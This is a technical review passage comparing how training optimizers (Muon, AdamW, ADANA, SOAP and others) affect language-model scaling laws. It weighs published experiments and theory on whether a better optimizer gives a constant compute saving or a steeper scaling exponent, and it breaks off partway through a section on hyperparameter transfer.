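Muon: L = 2.506 × C^−0.052.

Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's compute to reach the same loss, which is a compute multiplier of 1.9.

The exponents are nearly equal, as the constant-share view predicts. Muon's is slightly lower, so the fitted laws, taken literally, imply that its advantage shrinks with scale. But the runs cover only a 16-fold range of compute, over which a gap of 0.002 between exponents changes the loss by about 0.014 nats, less than the differences Kaplan's team saw between repeated runs. To show how much this small gap matters, the next table compares the multiplier from the fitted laws with the multipliers if the exponents were equal and if the gap were reversed.

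| Muon's compute (FLOP) | Fitted exponents | Equal exponents | Gap reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10¹⁹ (smallest run) | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 3.5 × 10²⁰ (largest run) | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.4 | 2.1 | 3.3 |

The three cases are almost impossible to tell apart within the experiment, but they differ by more than a factor of two at the scale of a large modern model. The fits also leave out irreducible loss. Because both optimizers used the same allocation, the study can't show whether Muon's best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower.

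Liu and colleagues found one case where Muon's advantage shrank in larger models trained on more tokens, because the original version had no weight decay. In a test with 800 million parameters and 100 billion tokens, the original Muon started faster than Muon with weight decay, but some of its weights grew very large. Adding AdamW's form of weight decay gave a lower final loss than either the original Muon or AdamW.

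The team also used Muon to train Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 2.24 billion active parameters, and AdamW to train a matching model. After 1.2 trillion tokens, which took about 46 times the compute of the largest scaling run, Moonlight scored 37.2% on the programming test HumanEval, against 29.3% for the AdamW model, and 19.8% on the MATH test, against 16.1%. The two were almost level on MMLU, and the AdamW model did better on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. Muon still helped at this scale, but the benchmark scores are too uneven to show whether the multiplier was still 1.9.

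### A similar saving on mixture-of-experts models

A second comparison across model sizes is consistent with a constant saving. Hägele, Hernández-Cano and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction*, trained mixture-of-experts models with 270 million to 810 million active parameters on 7.5 billion to 44 billion tokens. They compared AdamW, Muon and their own variant, MuonMD, which fixes the overall size of each weight matrix and learns separate scaling factors for its rows and columns. MuonMD outperformed the other two across the whole range of compute and reached AdamW's loss with roughly half the compute. Because this is one rough figure for the whole range, the saving could still change slowly with scale.

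The tuning was less thorough at the larger sizes. Hägele and colleagues swept the learning rate for each optimizer on the smallest model, then used published rules to adjust it for larger models and longer runs. They acknowledge that they didn't check how well the rules for AdamW and Muon worked in their setting and kept the batch size fixed when they varied the number of tokens. An error in either choice could change the slope of one of the curves or hide a real change in slope.

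### A saving of 10–15%

Researchers at Essential AI, a company in San Francisco, found a much smaller saving. In *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), they measured

R = tokens AdamW needs to reach a target loss / tokens Muon needs to reach it,

with the same model and batch size for both. They trained models with 100 million to 4 billion parameters on web text and Python code, and varied the batch size up to 16 million tokens. Muon needed 10–15% fewer tokens, so R was between about 1.11 and 1.18. Because the model size is the same on both sides, R is also the compute multiplier, apart from Muon's small extra cost per step.

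R stayed constant or rose as the batch grew. Beyond a certain batch size, any optimizer needs more tokens to reach the same loss, and the extra tokens AdamW needed grew at least as fast as the extra tokens Muon needed. Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) reported the same pattern in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, from much larger experiments with up to 72 billion total parameters and trillions of tokens. Muon and SOAP still trained efficiently with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW got worse.

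The saving may not be constant in practice. Developers use larger batches in larger runs, partly to finish sooner by spreading the work over more processors. If AdamW works poorly with those batches, Muon's saving will grow with scale. The constant-share view could still hold with each optimizer at its own best batch size, but a laboratory with a deadline may care more about the saving at large batch sizes.

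Model size had a less clear effect. To reach a loss of 3.2 nats, AdamW needed about 2 billion more tokens than Muon whether the model had 1, 2 or 4 billion parameters. Larger models reach a given loss with fewer tokens, so 2 billion is a larger share of their total. But they also pass 3.2 nats earlier in their training, so this compares models at different stages of training.

### Why the two savings differ

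Part of the gap between 1.9 and about 1.15 comes from how the saving was measured. Liu and colleagues compared the final losses of finished runs. The Essential AI team counted the tokens a run needed to reach a target loss, which understates the saving because every run followed a cosine schedule. Suppose Muon reaches AdamW's final loss after 88% of the tokens. Its learning rate has not finished decaying at that point, so a Muon run planned to end there would have had a lower loss, and a still shorter run would have matched AdamW.

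The setup and the baseline probably matter more. *AdamW or Muon?*, an independent test by lucaslingle, found almost no saving. Lucaslingle trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on about 26 billion tokens with each optimizer, using a separate learning-rate sweep for each. The best losses were 2.516 for AdamW and 2.514 for Muon. By Liu's AdamW law, AdamW would need only 1.5% more compute to match Muon's loss.

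Liu's runs with 1.1 billion parameters used a similar amount of text, 28.5 billion tokens, but their batches held about 1.6 million tokens. That is six times as many as the 262,000 in lucaslingle's test, which used a batch size tuned for AdamW. If Muon's advantage grows with batch size, this could explain much of the difference in the results. The data, architecture and tuning also differed, so nobody can assign the gap to one cause. Estimates of the saving differ between the studies by much more than Liu's fitted laws imply it changes within their range, so comparing multipliers from different studies is a risky way to look for a trend.

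### Seven optimizers, one data exponent

*Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Converge to the Same One-Third Optimal Data Scaling* (Lee, Basil and colleagues, September 2026) strengthened the theoretical case for a constant saving. The team tested seven optimizers on a problem simple enough to analyze. The optimizers reduced the loss at different rates per step, but when the team chose the best learning rate for each amount of data D, the loss fell as about D^(−1/3) for all of them.

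The network is a single layer modeled on the output layer of a language model. A fixed matrix, the teacher, turns a random vector of 32 numbers into scores for 128 classes, and the class with the highest score is the correct answer. A second matrix, the student, is trained from scratch to assign probabilities to the classes. No example is repeated during training.

The student's loss has two parts. The first, called radial, depends on the overall size of its weights. When the weights are small, the student spreads its probability too widely, even if they point in exactly the teacher's direction. This part of the loss falls as the weights grow. The second part, called tangential, comes from errors in direction. Training corrects these errors, but the noise in each batch keeps adding new ones.

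Each part falls as a power of the number of steps, with exponent α_r for the radial part and α_t for the tangential part. The measured exponents for two of the optimizers are as follows.

| Optimizer | α_r | α_t | 2α_r + α_t | Exponent for D after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 0.35 | 0.33 | 1.03 | 0.341 |
| Adam | 0.48 | 0.08 | 1.04 | 0.341 |

Weights grow faster under Adam because it keeps its steps large as gradients shrink. These large steps also preserve more of the noise, so errors in direction fade slowly.

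The learning rate η trades one part against the other. At a fixed batch size, the approximate theory gives

radial part = a / (ηD)^α_r

tangential part = b × η^(2α_r) / D^α_t,

where a and b are constants. A higher learning rate makes the weights grow faster but adds more noise. At the best learning rate, the two parts are in a fixed ratio. The tangential part responds to η with twice the exponent of the radial part, and solving for the best η gives a total loss that falls with D to the power of

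(2α_r + α_t) / 3.

The last step is to show that the numerator is always 1. Lee and colleagues describe each optimizer by a number q, which measures how strongly it enlarges its updates as the weights grow. Their theory then gives

α_r = 1 / (3 − q) and α_t = (1 − q) / (3 − q).

Twice the first plus the second is (3 − q) / (3 − q), which equals 1 for any q. This is the sum rule. An optimizer with a higher q reduces the radial part faster and the tangential part more slowly, and the two effects cancel after tuning.

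The other five optimizers were Muon, three intermediates between plain gradient descent and Adam, and SignGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry. All seven roughly followed the sum rule, and six had tuned exponents within 2.5% of 1/3. SignGD reached 1/3 only when the team also tuned its batch size. The team also tested learning-rate schedules for plain gradient descent and Adam. Both cosine decay and a constant rate followed by decay lowered the loss by 30–60% but left the exponent within 0.03 of 1/3, as long as the peak learning rate was realistic.

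The result depends on tuning at each D. The best learning rate for plain gradient descent hardly changed with D, but for Adam it fell roughly as D^(−0.25). A researcher who used one learning rate for all run lengths could have concluded that Adam has a different data exponent.

### How far the one-third result carries

The exponent of 1/3 falls between the two fitted values of β for Chinchilla, 0.28 and 0.37. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the range is wide and both values come from the same set of experiments. Predictions about settings had mixed success. For Muon, the best learning rate grew with batch size to the power of 0.570, close to the 0.558 that others had reported for language models. For Adam, the best learning rate fell as D^(−0.25), more slowly than the D^(−0.32) reported for language models, and under a cosine schedule it fell more slowly still, as D^(−0.16).

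A one-layer network is very different from a transformer. Developers normally use Muon on the hidden layers and Adam on the output layer, so Lee and colleagues tested Muon on the part of a language model where it is least used. Their network has no hidden layers, where an optimizer could help the model learn better features. They also used no weight decay, which Liu's team had found necessary for Muon at scale.

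The data differ too, because the teacher's answer is always certain, whereas many different words can follow a passage of text. Lee and colleagues expect the power law to hold only over an intermediate range when answers are uncertain. They also show that the exponent can exceed 1/3 if few examples lie close to the boundary between two classes, but that it is still the same for every optimizer. This fits the claim that the data, not the optimizer, determine the exponent.

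Even if the result holds for transformers, it applies only to the data term. The experiment doesn't vary model size, so it can't show that α or the exponent for compute stays the same. If α is also unchanged, a better optimizer acts as the constant multiplier derived earlier. With β at 1/3, a twofold saving would require the data coefficient B to be about 21% lower.

### Large models trained with Muon

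Developers quickly adopted Muon for models much larger than Moonlight, which was trained on 5.7 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two mixture-of-experts models that used Muon for most of their components. The smaller has 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and was trained on 32 trillion tokens. The larger has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The developers chose Muon for faster convergence and greater stability.

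*Motif 3* (2026) also reports using Muon as the primary optimizer throughout training. Its developers had to add a safeguard, QK-Clip, which shrinks certain attention weights when the scores they produce grow too large. According to PyTorch, Moonshot AI used a variant, MuonClip, for Kimi K2, and Zhipu AI confirmed using Muon for GLM-4.5 and the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.

These models show that Muon works at a scale far beyond the published comparisons. Counting only active parameters, C = 6ND gives about 10²⁵ FLOP for the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, nearly 28,000 times the compute of Liu's largest scaling run. Adoption is also weak evidence that the saving persists at scale. Muon needs whole matrices for each update, so spreading it over many processors takes extra engineering, which developers would be less likely to do if the saving disappeared.

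But adoption is almost no evidence about the exponents. A laboratory doesn't train a second trillion-parameter model with AdamW for comparison, and its new models also differ from its older ones in architecture and data. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the earlier table gives multipliers of 1.4, 2.1 and 3.3 under three assumptions about the exponents. Any of these would save millions of GPU hours on a large enough run, so a developer could reasonably choose Muon in all three cases. Muon also stores one running average per parameter where AdamW stores two, so a laboratory might want it even if it saved only a little compute.

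### What would count against the view

If the saving grew or shrank steadily with scale, even after researchers tuned each optimizer at each scale, that would be evidence against a constant share. The trend needs to be steady because a single pair of large runs could differ by chance. The tuning needs to cover batch size and weight decay as well as learning rate, because Muon without weight decay appeared to lose its advantage in longer runs, and AdamW with an oversized batch would make Muon's advantage appear to grow.

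The method Muon uses to approximate its ideal update may also need to change with scale. It consists of a few rounds of matrix multiplication, which work poorly on directions that are very weak compared with the rest of the matrix. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) tracked the strengths of these directions in models with 77 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Its projections suggest that the usual approximation could fail in some late layers of the largest models unless developers adjust it. If Muon's compute saving shrank for this reason, a more accurate approximation could restore it.

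The test also needs a wide range of compute. With exponents near 0.05, a gap of 0.002 between them changes the multiplier by only about 11% over the 16-fold range in Liu's experiment. Over a 10,000-fold range, the change would be about 40%, which careful tuning and repeated runs could detect.

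## The view that the optimizer changes the scaling exponent

The opposing view starts from the patterns a model learns last. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the k-th most common word is 1/k as frequent as the most common one. In a 50,257-word vocabulary that followed the law exactly, each word outside the top thousand would appear less than once in 11,000 words, but together these words would make up about a third of the text.

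A small model in a short run improves mostly by learning common patterns, which any reasonable optimizer handles quickly. As models and datasets grow, more of the remaining loss comes from rare patterns, which contribute little to the average gradient. An optimizer that learns rare patterns faster would therefore help more in larger runs, and its loss would fall more steeply with scale. A law fitted to AdamW runs would then underestimate what extra compute could achieve with the better optimizer, and using that law to divide the compute between model size and data would give a poor split.

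### How the spectrum sets the exponent

The argument is easiest to follow for a loss made of independent quadratic terms,

L = ½ Σ λᵢ δᵢ²,

where δᵢ is the remaining error in direction i and λᵢ is the curvature in that direction. The list of curvatures, from largest to smallest, is the spectrum. Each step of gradient descent multiplies δᵢ by 1 − ηλᵢ. The learning rate η can't exceed 2/λ₁, or the error in the steepest direction would grow. If λ₁ is 1, learning direction i therefore takes roughly 1/λᵢ steps.

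Suppose the spectrum is a power law, λᵢ = 1/i^p. After t steps, gradient descent has learned about the first t^(1/p) directions. If direction i starts with a share of the loss proportional to 1/i^q, with q above 1, the directions it has not yet learned hold a loss of about

t^(−(q−1)/p).

This is a power law in the number of steps. Its exponent depends on the task, through q, and on how uneven the loss's curvature is, through p.

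An optimizer that learned every direction twice as fast would halve the number of steps but leave the exponent unchanged. To change the exponent, an optimizer has to speed up the slow directions more than the fast ones. A preconditioner does this by rescaling the gradient in each direction. If it divides by √λᵢ, direction i takes about i^(p/2) steps and the exponent doubles. Dividing by λᵢ lets the optimizer learn all directions equally fast. Acceleration, a form of momentum whose memory of past gradients lengthens during training, also needs only about 1/√λᵢ steps per direction when the gradients contain no noise. The table shows the effect of doubling the exponent when p and q are both 2.

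| Steps | Loss left by gradient descent | Loss left with the doubled exponent | Steps gradient descent needs to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 100 million |

In Chinchilla's formula, a change of this kind would raise β, because the number of steps is proportional to D at a fixed batch size. Doubling β in the corrected fit would raise the exponent of the reducible loss with compute from 0.178 to 0.236. This is an increase of only about a third, because the parameter term would fall no faster than before. The allocation exponent for N would rise from 0.51 to 0.68, close to Kaplan's 0.73, so the rule of growing parameters and data equally would no longer hold.

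### Word frequencies as a spectrum

*Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) analyzes a case where rare words are exactly the slow directions. A bigram model predicts the next token from the current one alone. The paper's model is a single weight matrix trained with squared error, and the curvature for each current token equals that token's frequency. Under Zipf's law, p is therefore 1.

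This is the worst case for gradient descent. Each tenfold range of ranks holds about the same share of the loss, so gradient descent has to fit nearly the whole vocabulary. For a vocabulary of d tokens, it needs about ½ × d^(1−ε) steps to reduce the excess loss to a fraction ε of its starting value.

Kunstner and Bach compared gradient descent with sign descent (SignGD), a common stand-in for Adam that moves every weight by the same amount at each step, so the weights for rare words move as fast as those for common ones. But the weights eventually jump back and forth around their best values, so the step size has to suit the length of the run. With a well-chosen step size, the number of steps needed to remove a given share of the excess loss grows only as √d, where d is the vocabulary size. For 32,000 tokens, the formulas give about 5,700 steps for gradient descent and 210 for sign descent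 to remove 90% of the excess loss. Doubling the vocabulary adds 87% to the steps for gradient descent and 41% to those for sign descent. Bigram models trained on web text followed these predictions closely.

Sign descent's advantage over gradient descent depends on the data. If token frequencies fell faster than under Zipf's law, the number of steps gradient descent needs wouldn't depend on vocabulary size, but sign descent would still need more steps for a larger vocabulary.

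Here the optimizer's advantage clearly grows with the size of the vocabulary, but developers don't increase vocabulary size in step with N and D. The analysis also uses exact gradients, without the noise of small batches. It compares gradient descent with something like Adam, and Hestness and Gundlach both measured nearly equal exponents for that pair in real networks. Lee and colleagues, whose one-layer model has no power law in its data, found the same data exponent for every tuned optimizer. The theoretical answer therefore depends on whether the power law in the loss comes from the data's spectrum or from somewhere else.

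### Five optimizers in a random-feature model

*On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) makes the boldest claim that the optimizer changes the scaling exponent. It uses random-feature regression, in which a network's first layer has fixed random weights and training adjusts only the N output weights. The inputs have 1,000 dimensions, and the i-th dimension has variance 1/i^(1+s), so a larger s means a steeper spectrum. A second network with 100 hidden units generates the target outputs.

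They tested five optimizers on six spectra and eight model sizes, with ten random seeds for each combination. Three are simplified versions of familiar optimizers. Diagonal rescaling represents AdamW. The natural gradient, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the curvature matrix, represents Shampoo, and a version that multiplies it by the inverse square root of that matrix represents Muon. The table gives the exponent with which loss fell as N grew from 200 to 5,000.

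| Optimizer | s = 0.25 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.296 | 0.118 | 0.014 |
| Sign descent | 0.228 | 0.079 | −0.007 |
| Diagonal (AdamW) | 0.302 | 0.163 | 0.052 |
| Inverse square root (Muon) | 0.351 | 0.308 | 0.221 |
| Natural gradient (Shampoo) | 0.351 | 0.314 | 0.205 |

Ramani and Jain consider s = 1 typical of language. At that value, doubling N lowers the loss by 20% with the natural gradient and by 8% with gradient descent. The comparison between the stand-ins for Muon and AdamW is more relevant to language models, and there Muon's stand-in has an exponent 1.9 times as large as AdamW's.

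Sign descent didn't help here, although it did in the bigram model. Its fits were too noisy to conclude much from (at s = 1, model size explained only 18% of the variation in loss), but a difference between the two models is also plausible. In the bigram model, every rare word has its own weights, so treating each weight separately is enough to speed up learning of that word. With random features, each weight affects many directions at once, and an optimizer has to use the whole matrix to find the directions that are learned slowly. This would fit the usual practice of applying Adam to the embeddings and Muon to the hidden layers.

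The measured exponents have a serious weakness because every iterative run lasted 2,000 steps, whatever the model size. The theory above implies that, at s = 1, gradient descent learns only about 50 directions in that many steps. A larger model can represent more directions, but gradient descent does not learn them before the run ends, so its curve flattens.

Ramani and Jain checked for this and found that gradient descent's loss at N = 5,000 was about 86% above the lowest possible at that size. They attribute part of the advantage to the limited number of steps, but for the natural gradient, the step limit must explain almost all of it. The problem has a single minimum, which gradient descent would also reach eventually, and their program computed the natural-gradient result by solving for that minimum directly. An excess that grew from negligible at N = 200 to 86% at N = 5,000 would lower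 the slope by ln 1.86 / ln 25, or 0.19, which is close to the measured difference of 0.196.

Developers don't train language models to convergence either, as a defender could point out, but they do train larger models for longer. If the number of steps grew in proportion to N, gradient descent would learn about √N directions at s = 1, while the natural gradient could still use all N. So the theory still gives different exponents for the two optimizers, but the experiment doesn't measure them.

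The choice of s = 1 for language is also doubtful. Ramani and Jain base it on Zipf's law, but in Kunstner and Bach's model Zipf's law gives variances of 1/i, which corresponds to s = 0. Ramani and Jain describe s = 0 as a flat spectrum where preconditioning adds nothing, but a 1/i spectrum is far from flat, and gradient descent did worst on it in the bigram model.

Ramani and Jain think the change in exponent is real at moderate scale but may shrink with model size, possibly to zero. A transformer learns its features during training, and this may even out the spectrum without help from the optimizer. They propose testing this directly by training transformers of four sizes, from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with both AdamW and Muon, on both ordinary text and text processed to flatten its spectrum. If they are right, Muon's advantage should shrink on the flattened text. The 16 runs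 would take about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP (using C = 6ND), easily within the compute budget of a well-funded laboratory.

### The rank of rare-token representations

Other evidence comes from inside trained transformers. Jha and Reagen (2026), in *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, asked how much of a wider layer a model uses. They trained GPT-style models of about 160 million parameters on 3.15 billion tokens and varied the width of the feed-forward blocks from one to eight times the model's width. At each width, they changed only the optimizer.

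To measure how much of the layer a model uses, they recorded its activations on many tokens and calculated how the variance divides among independent directions. If direction i holds a fraction pᵢ of the variance, the hard rank is

R = 1 / Σ pᵢ².

Four directions with equal shares have a hard rank of 4. If one direction holds 70% and the other three hold 10% each, the hard rank is 1.9. Jha and Reagen then fitted R ∝ width^b separately for common and rare tokens. Their rarest group contains the least frequent tokens, which together make up a third of the text.

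For that group, b was 0.44 under AdamW and 1.02 under Muon. Doubling the width therefore raised the hard rank by 36% with AdamW and by 103% with Muon. The fits are rough, with width explaining 66% of the variation under AdamW and 81% under Muon. But no learning rate tested closed the gap, and models of about 350 million parameters gave similar exponents, 0.39 and 1.13.

These results support the first half of the argument, that Muon treats rare patterns differently. They don't show that loss falls faster with scale, because b describes how a property of the activations grows with the width of one type of layer, not how loss falls with compute. Every model in the sweep also trained on the same amount of text.

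Jha and Reagen's own results show that the two are only loosely connected. When they trained the AdamW models for twice as long, the loss fell at every width, but b for all tokens together dropped from 0.29 to 0.03. The perplexities on their project page, *Optimizer-Induced Spectral Scaling Laws* (2026), allow a more direct check. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so the difference in loss between two models is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their perplexities.

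| Feed-forward width / model width | AdamW perplexity | Muon perplexity | Gap in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.15 | 31.79 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 36.79 | 29.83 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 34.12 | 28.65 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 34.34 | 27.90 | 0.21 |
| 6 | 31.68 | 26.85 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 32.43 | 26.15 | 0.22 |

Muon's lead over AdamW shows no clear trend as the layers get wider, even though its rank exponent is more than twice AdamW's. The AdamW results are also suspect, since the loss rose when the layer width went from six to eight times the model width. Muon also beat AdamW runs that lasted twice as long. This is a larger saving than Liu's team found, which suggests that AdamW's settings were poor.

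### Momentum with a growing memory

Acceleration is the other route to a higher exponent, but ordinary momentum doesn't provide it. The model barely changes in ten small steps, so an average over the last ten gradients is almost the same as the current gradient, and using it has nearly the same effect as raising the learning rate. To get acceleration, the optimizer's memory of past gradients has to lengthen as training goes on. But a long memory also accumulates noise from every batch, and the textbook version of acceleration diverges.

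Ferbach, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD*, found a compromise for a random-feature model with noisy gradients by letting the memory grow with the number of steps while gradually reducing the weight on it. In the notation above, the best stable schedule multiplies the exponent for training steps by up to 2 − 1/p, which is 1.5 for p = 2, compared with 2 without noise. The improvement disappears as p approaches 1, the value that Zipf's law gives in the bigram model. Whether anything can beat plain gradient descent's exponent below p = 1 is an open question.

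Ferbach and colleagues also trained LSTM language models and again got a higher exponent than with plain gradient descent. Their work is the clearest demonstration, in theory and on real text, that an optimizer can change an exponent. But their baseline was plain gradient descent, which developers of large language models don't use.

Much the same group then adapted the idea to AdamW. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, introduced an optimizer called ADANA. AdamW keeps β₁ and β₂ constant, whereas ADANA sets both to

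1 − 8 / (8 + t)

at step t, so its running averages always cover about the last eighth of the run. Weight decay falls roughly as 1/t. The update adds the current gradient to the long average, which it multiplies by (1 + t)^(1−κ). The constant κ controls the damping. With κ = 0.85, the multiplier is about 5 after 80,000 steps. With κ = 0, it would be 80,000, and training would be unstable.

They compared ADANA with AdamW, Muon and another long-memory optimizer on transformers with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter. They tuned the learning rate for each optimizer on models with up to about 660 million parameters and extrapolated it for the larger ones. At the largest scale, AdamW needed about 40% more compute than ADANA to reach the same loss. Giving AdamW the decaying schedule for weight decay improved its efficiency by around 10%, which accounts for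 about a quarter of that gap.

The gain grew with scale when κ was 0.85, but shrank to less than 20% for the largest models when κ was 0.75. Muon's advantage over AdamW also shrank. A developer who picked the wrong κ from small runs could therefore have reached the opposite conclusion about the same optimizer.

Batch size could mislead in the other direction, because poor results on the smallest models make a scaling curve look steeper. The main runs used small batches of about 65,000 tokens. With batches eight times larger, ADANA did badly on the smallest models, then improved steadily relative to AdamW as the models grew. Ferbach and colleagues attribute the early results to the batch being too large for such short runs, the smallest of which had only 1,743 steps.

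### A growing saving with nearly equal slopes

The abstract of the ADANA paper describes gains that persist and even improve with scale, but an appendix concludes that the optimizers have nearly the same exponents. Both statements can be true. A single power law fitted the runs poorly at both ends, so Ferbach and colleagues used the sum of two:

L = 0.106 + b / C^c + e / C^f,

with C in petaFLOP-hours (3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP). The first power law dominates the slope at small scale and the second at large scale. All the optimizers share the constant 0.106.

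| Optimizer | b | c | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.405 | 0.211 | 2.68 | 0.030 |
| ADANA (κ = 0.85) | 0.404 | 0.217 | 2.64 | 0.030 |
| Muon | 0.404 | 0.217 | 2.65 | 0.029 |

By these formulas, ADANA's loss is about 0.04 nats below AdamW's at both 186 million and 2.6 billion parameters. But AdamW's curve is flatter at the larger scale, so AdamW needs a larger increase in compute to close that gap. The compute multiplier rises from about 1.3 to 1.5, close to what the team measured, although the exponents hardly differ. A multiplier that grows over the range of an experiment therefore does not prove that the exponent is better. If f is the same for both optimizers, the multiplier will level off.

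The fits can't show whether f is the same. Ferbach and colleagues call the differences modest and want larger experiments. Their exponents also depend heavily on the assumed irreducible loss. For the AdamW runs alone, a single power law has an exponent of 0.048 if the irreducible loss is close to zero and 0.074 if it is 1.05. When all the optimizers share one value for the irreducible loss, the exponents lie between 0.073 and 0.077. The assumed irreducible loss therefore changes the exponent several times more than the choice of optimizer does. Volkova and colleagues found the same instability when they fitted each optimizer separately, and chose to assume shared exponents.

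### Published exponents

Ferbach and colleagues also collected loss exponents from earlier work, including OpenAI's GPT-4 report and a 2024 scaling study from DeepSeek. They estimated the values for those two sources from published figures.

| Work | Exponent without a constant | Exponent with a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 0.050 | |
| GPT-3 | 0.048 | |
| Chinchilla | 0.05 | 0.154 |
| GPT-4 | 0.067 | 0.120 |
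| DeepSeek | 0.048 | |
| Porian | 0.050 | |
| ADANA paper, AdamW runs | 0.048 | 0.074 |

Apart from GPT-4, whose loss OpenAI measured on code, the exponents fitted without a constant are remarkably similar given how much the datasets and model sizes differ. This is weaker evidence about optimizers than it seems, because nearly all the studies used Adam or AdamW. The survey's only entry on matrix-preconditioned optimizers, a comparison by Shikai Qiu and colleagues, found exponents between 0.049 and 0.051 for AdamW, Muon and Shampoo. Even a gap of 0.002 could matter for a frontier model, as the extrapolations of Liu's Muon results showed.

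The clearest change in slope within a single study came from another part of the training recipe, the rules for how a network's initial weights and learning rates depend on its size. According to the survey, changing these rules with a method called CompleteP raised the exponent from 0.051 to 0.056. If that difference held, the compute multiplier would grow by about 25% with every tenfold increase in compute.

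## What comparisons of tuned optimizers show

Researchers can tell whether an optimizer's compute multiplier stays level or keeps rising with scale only if they have suitable settings for every optimizer at every scale, including scales where tuning would take too much compute. The most careful comparisons find different trends, probably mostly because of differences in those settings.

### Eleven optimizers, each tuned separately

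Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared eleven optimizers on Llama-style models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. They trained on one, two, four and eight times Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. Muon, SOAP, Kron and Scion (a close relative of Muon) work on whole matrices. Most of the others modify AdamW. NAdamW, for example, changes how it uses momentum.

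The team tuned each optimizer in three stages. They first changed one setting at a time on six combinations of model size and data, keeping each change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003 nats, until no change did. They then used six more combinations to retune only the settings whose best values had changed with scale. For AdamW these were the learning rate, warmup, weight decay and batch size, and for Muon only the learning rate. Finally, they fitted a formula in N and D to the best values and used it to choose settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models.

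They measured an optimizer's speedup over AdamW as the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss, divided by the number that optimizer had used. To estimate AdamW's token count, they fitted its loss at each model size as a constant plus a power law in D, the number of training tokens.

No optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The matrix-preconditioned ones did best, with speedups of up to 1.4 times at 130 million parameters, about 1.3 at 300 million and 520 million, and about 1.1 at 1.2 billion. At 1.2 billion, NAdamW was about as fast as Muon, and neither optimizer's model scored higher than AdamW's on benchmarks any longer. After 193 billion tokens, the AdamW model averaged 67.15%, the Muon model 66.98% and the NAdamW model 66.70%.

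If the speedup falls along a straight line on logarithmic axes, from 1.4 at 130 million parameters to 1.1 at 1.2 billion, it reaches 1.0, or no speedup, at about 3 billion. Wen and colleagues instead fitted separate scaling laws to AdamW and Muon, and predicted that Muon would finish with a slightly higher loss than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter.

Neither view predicts these results. Under a constant share, the speedup would be the same everywhere, but it fell as models grew and, for models of up to 520 million parameters, rose with more data. A higher data exponent could explain the rise but not the fall. The ranking also changed with the data. Muon was best at up to four times Chinchilla's ratio of data to parameters, but SOAP and Kron overtook it at eight times. At sixteen times, SOAP beat Muon at both model sizes tested.

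The decline is inferred from very small differences in loss. Under the corrected Chinchilla fit, a 1.1-fold saving at 193 billion tokens lowers the loss by 0.005 nats, and a 1.4-fold saving lowers it by 0.018. When Wen and colleagues decided which settings to retune, they counted any configuration within 0.0064 nats of the best as good enough. A setting could therefore be judged insensitive to scale even if failing to retune it raised the loss by as much as Muon's remaining advantage.

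### How a weak baseline inflates a speedup

Developers of new optimizers have often reported twofold speedups over AdamW. Several used a training recipe from GPT-3 as their baseline, with a peak learning rate of 0.0006 for a model of about 100 million parameters. Wen and colleagues found that tuning this learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast. If a developer tuned only the new optimizer, one no better than AdamW could therefore appear twice as fast, and one that was truly 1.4 times as fast could appear 2.8 times as fast.

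Even with a good learning rate, an optimizer's other settings can still need tuning. Wen and colleagues began tuning AdamW with a learning rate of 0.008, which turned out to be the best value, yet doubling the warmup and halving the batch size lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.263. With a compute exponent of 0.05, achieving the same reduction by scaling up would take about 24% more compute.

Optimizers can need different settings, so using the same ones for both doesn't make a comparison fair. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW, 0.5 for Kron and 0.6 for Lion, an optimizer that stores less information than AdamW. Kron beat AdamW only with the higher value. Comparing optimizers partway through training is also unreliable, because their loss curves can cross several times while the learning rate decays.

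Batch size can also reverse a ranking. A benchmark by Semenov and colleagues placed two AdamW variants ahead of Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute the conflict with their own results largely to batch size. Semenov's most thoroughly tuned runs used batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, while Wen's used at least 400,000. Gradients from small batches are noisy, which favors optimizers that average out the noise.

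### A steady saving under different scaling rules

Three months later, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated much of this comparison in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* and found no decline with model size. They trained four models with the same widths and depths as Wen's (190 million to 1.4 billion parameters by Qiu's count) on 20 tokens per parameter. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo each had a compute multiplier of about 1.4 over AdamW at every size.

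Qiu and colleagues tuned each optimizer only on the smallest model, then used rules to adjust the settings for the larger ones. The rule for the learning rate, Maximal Update Parameterization (μP), is meant to make one training step change each layer's output by about the same amount whatever the layer's width.

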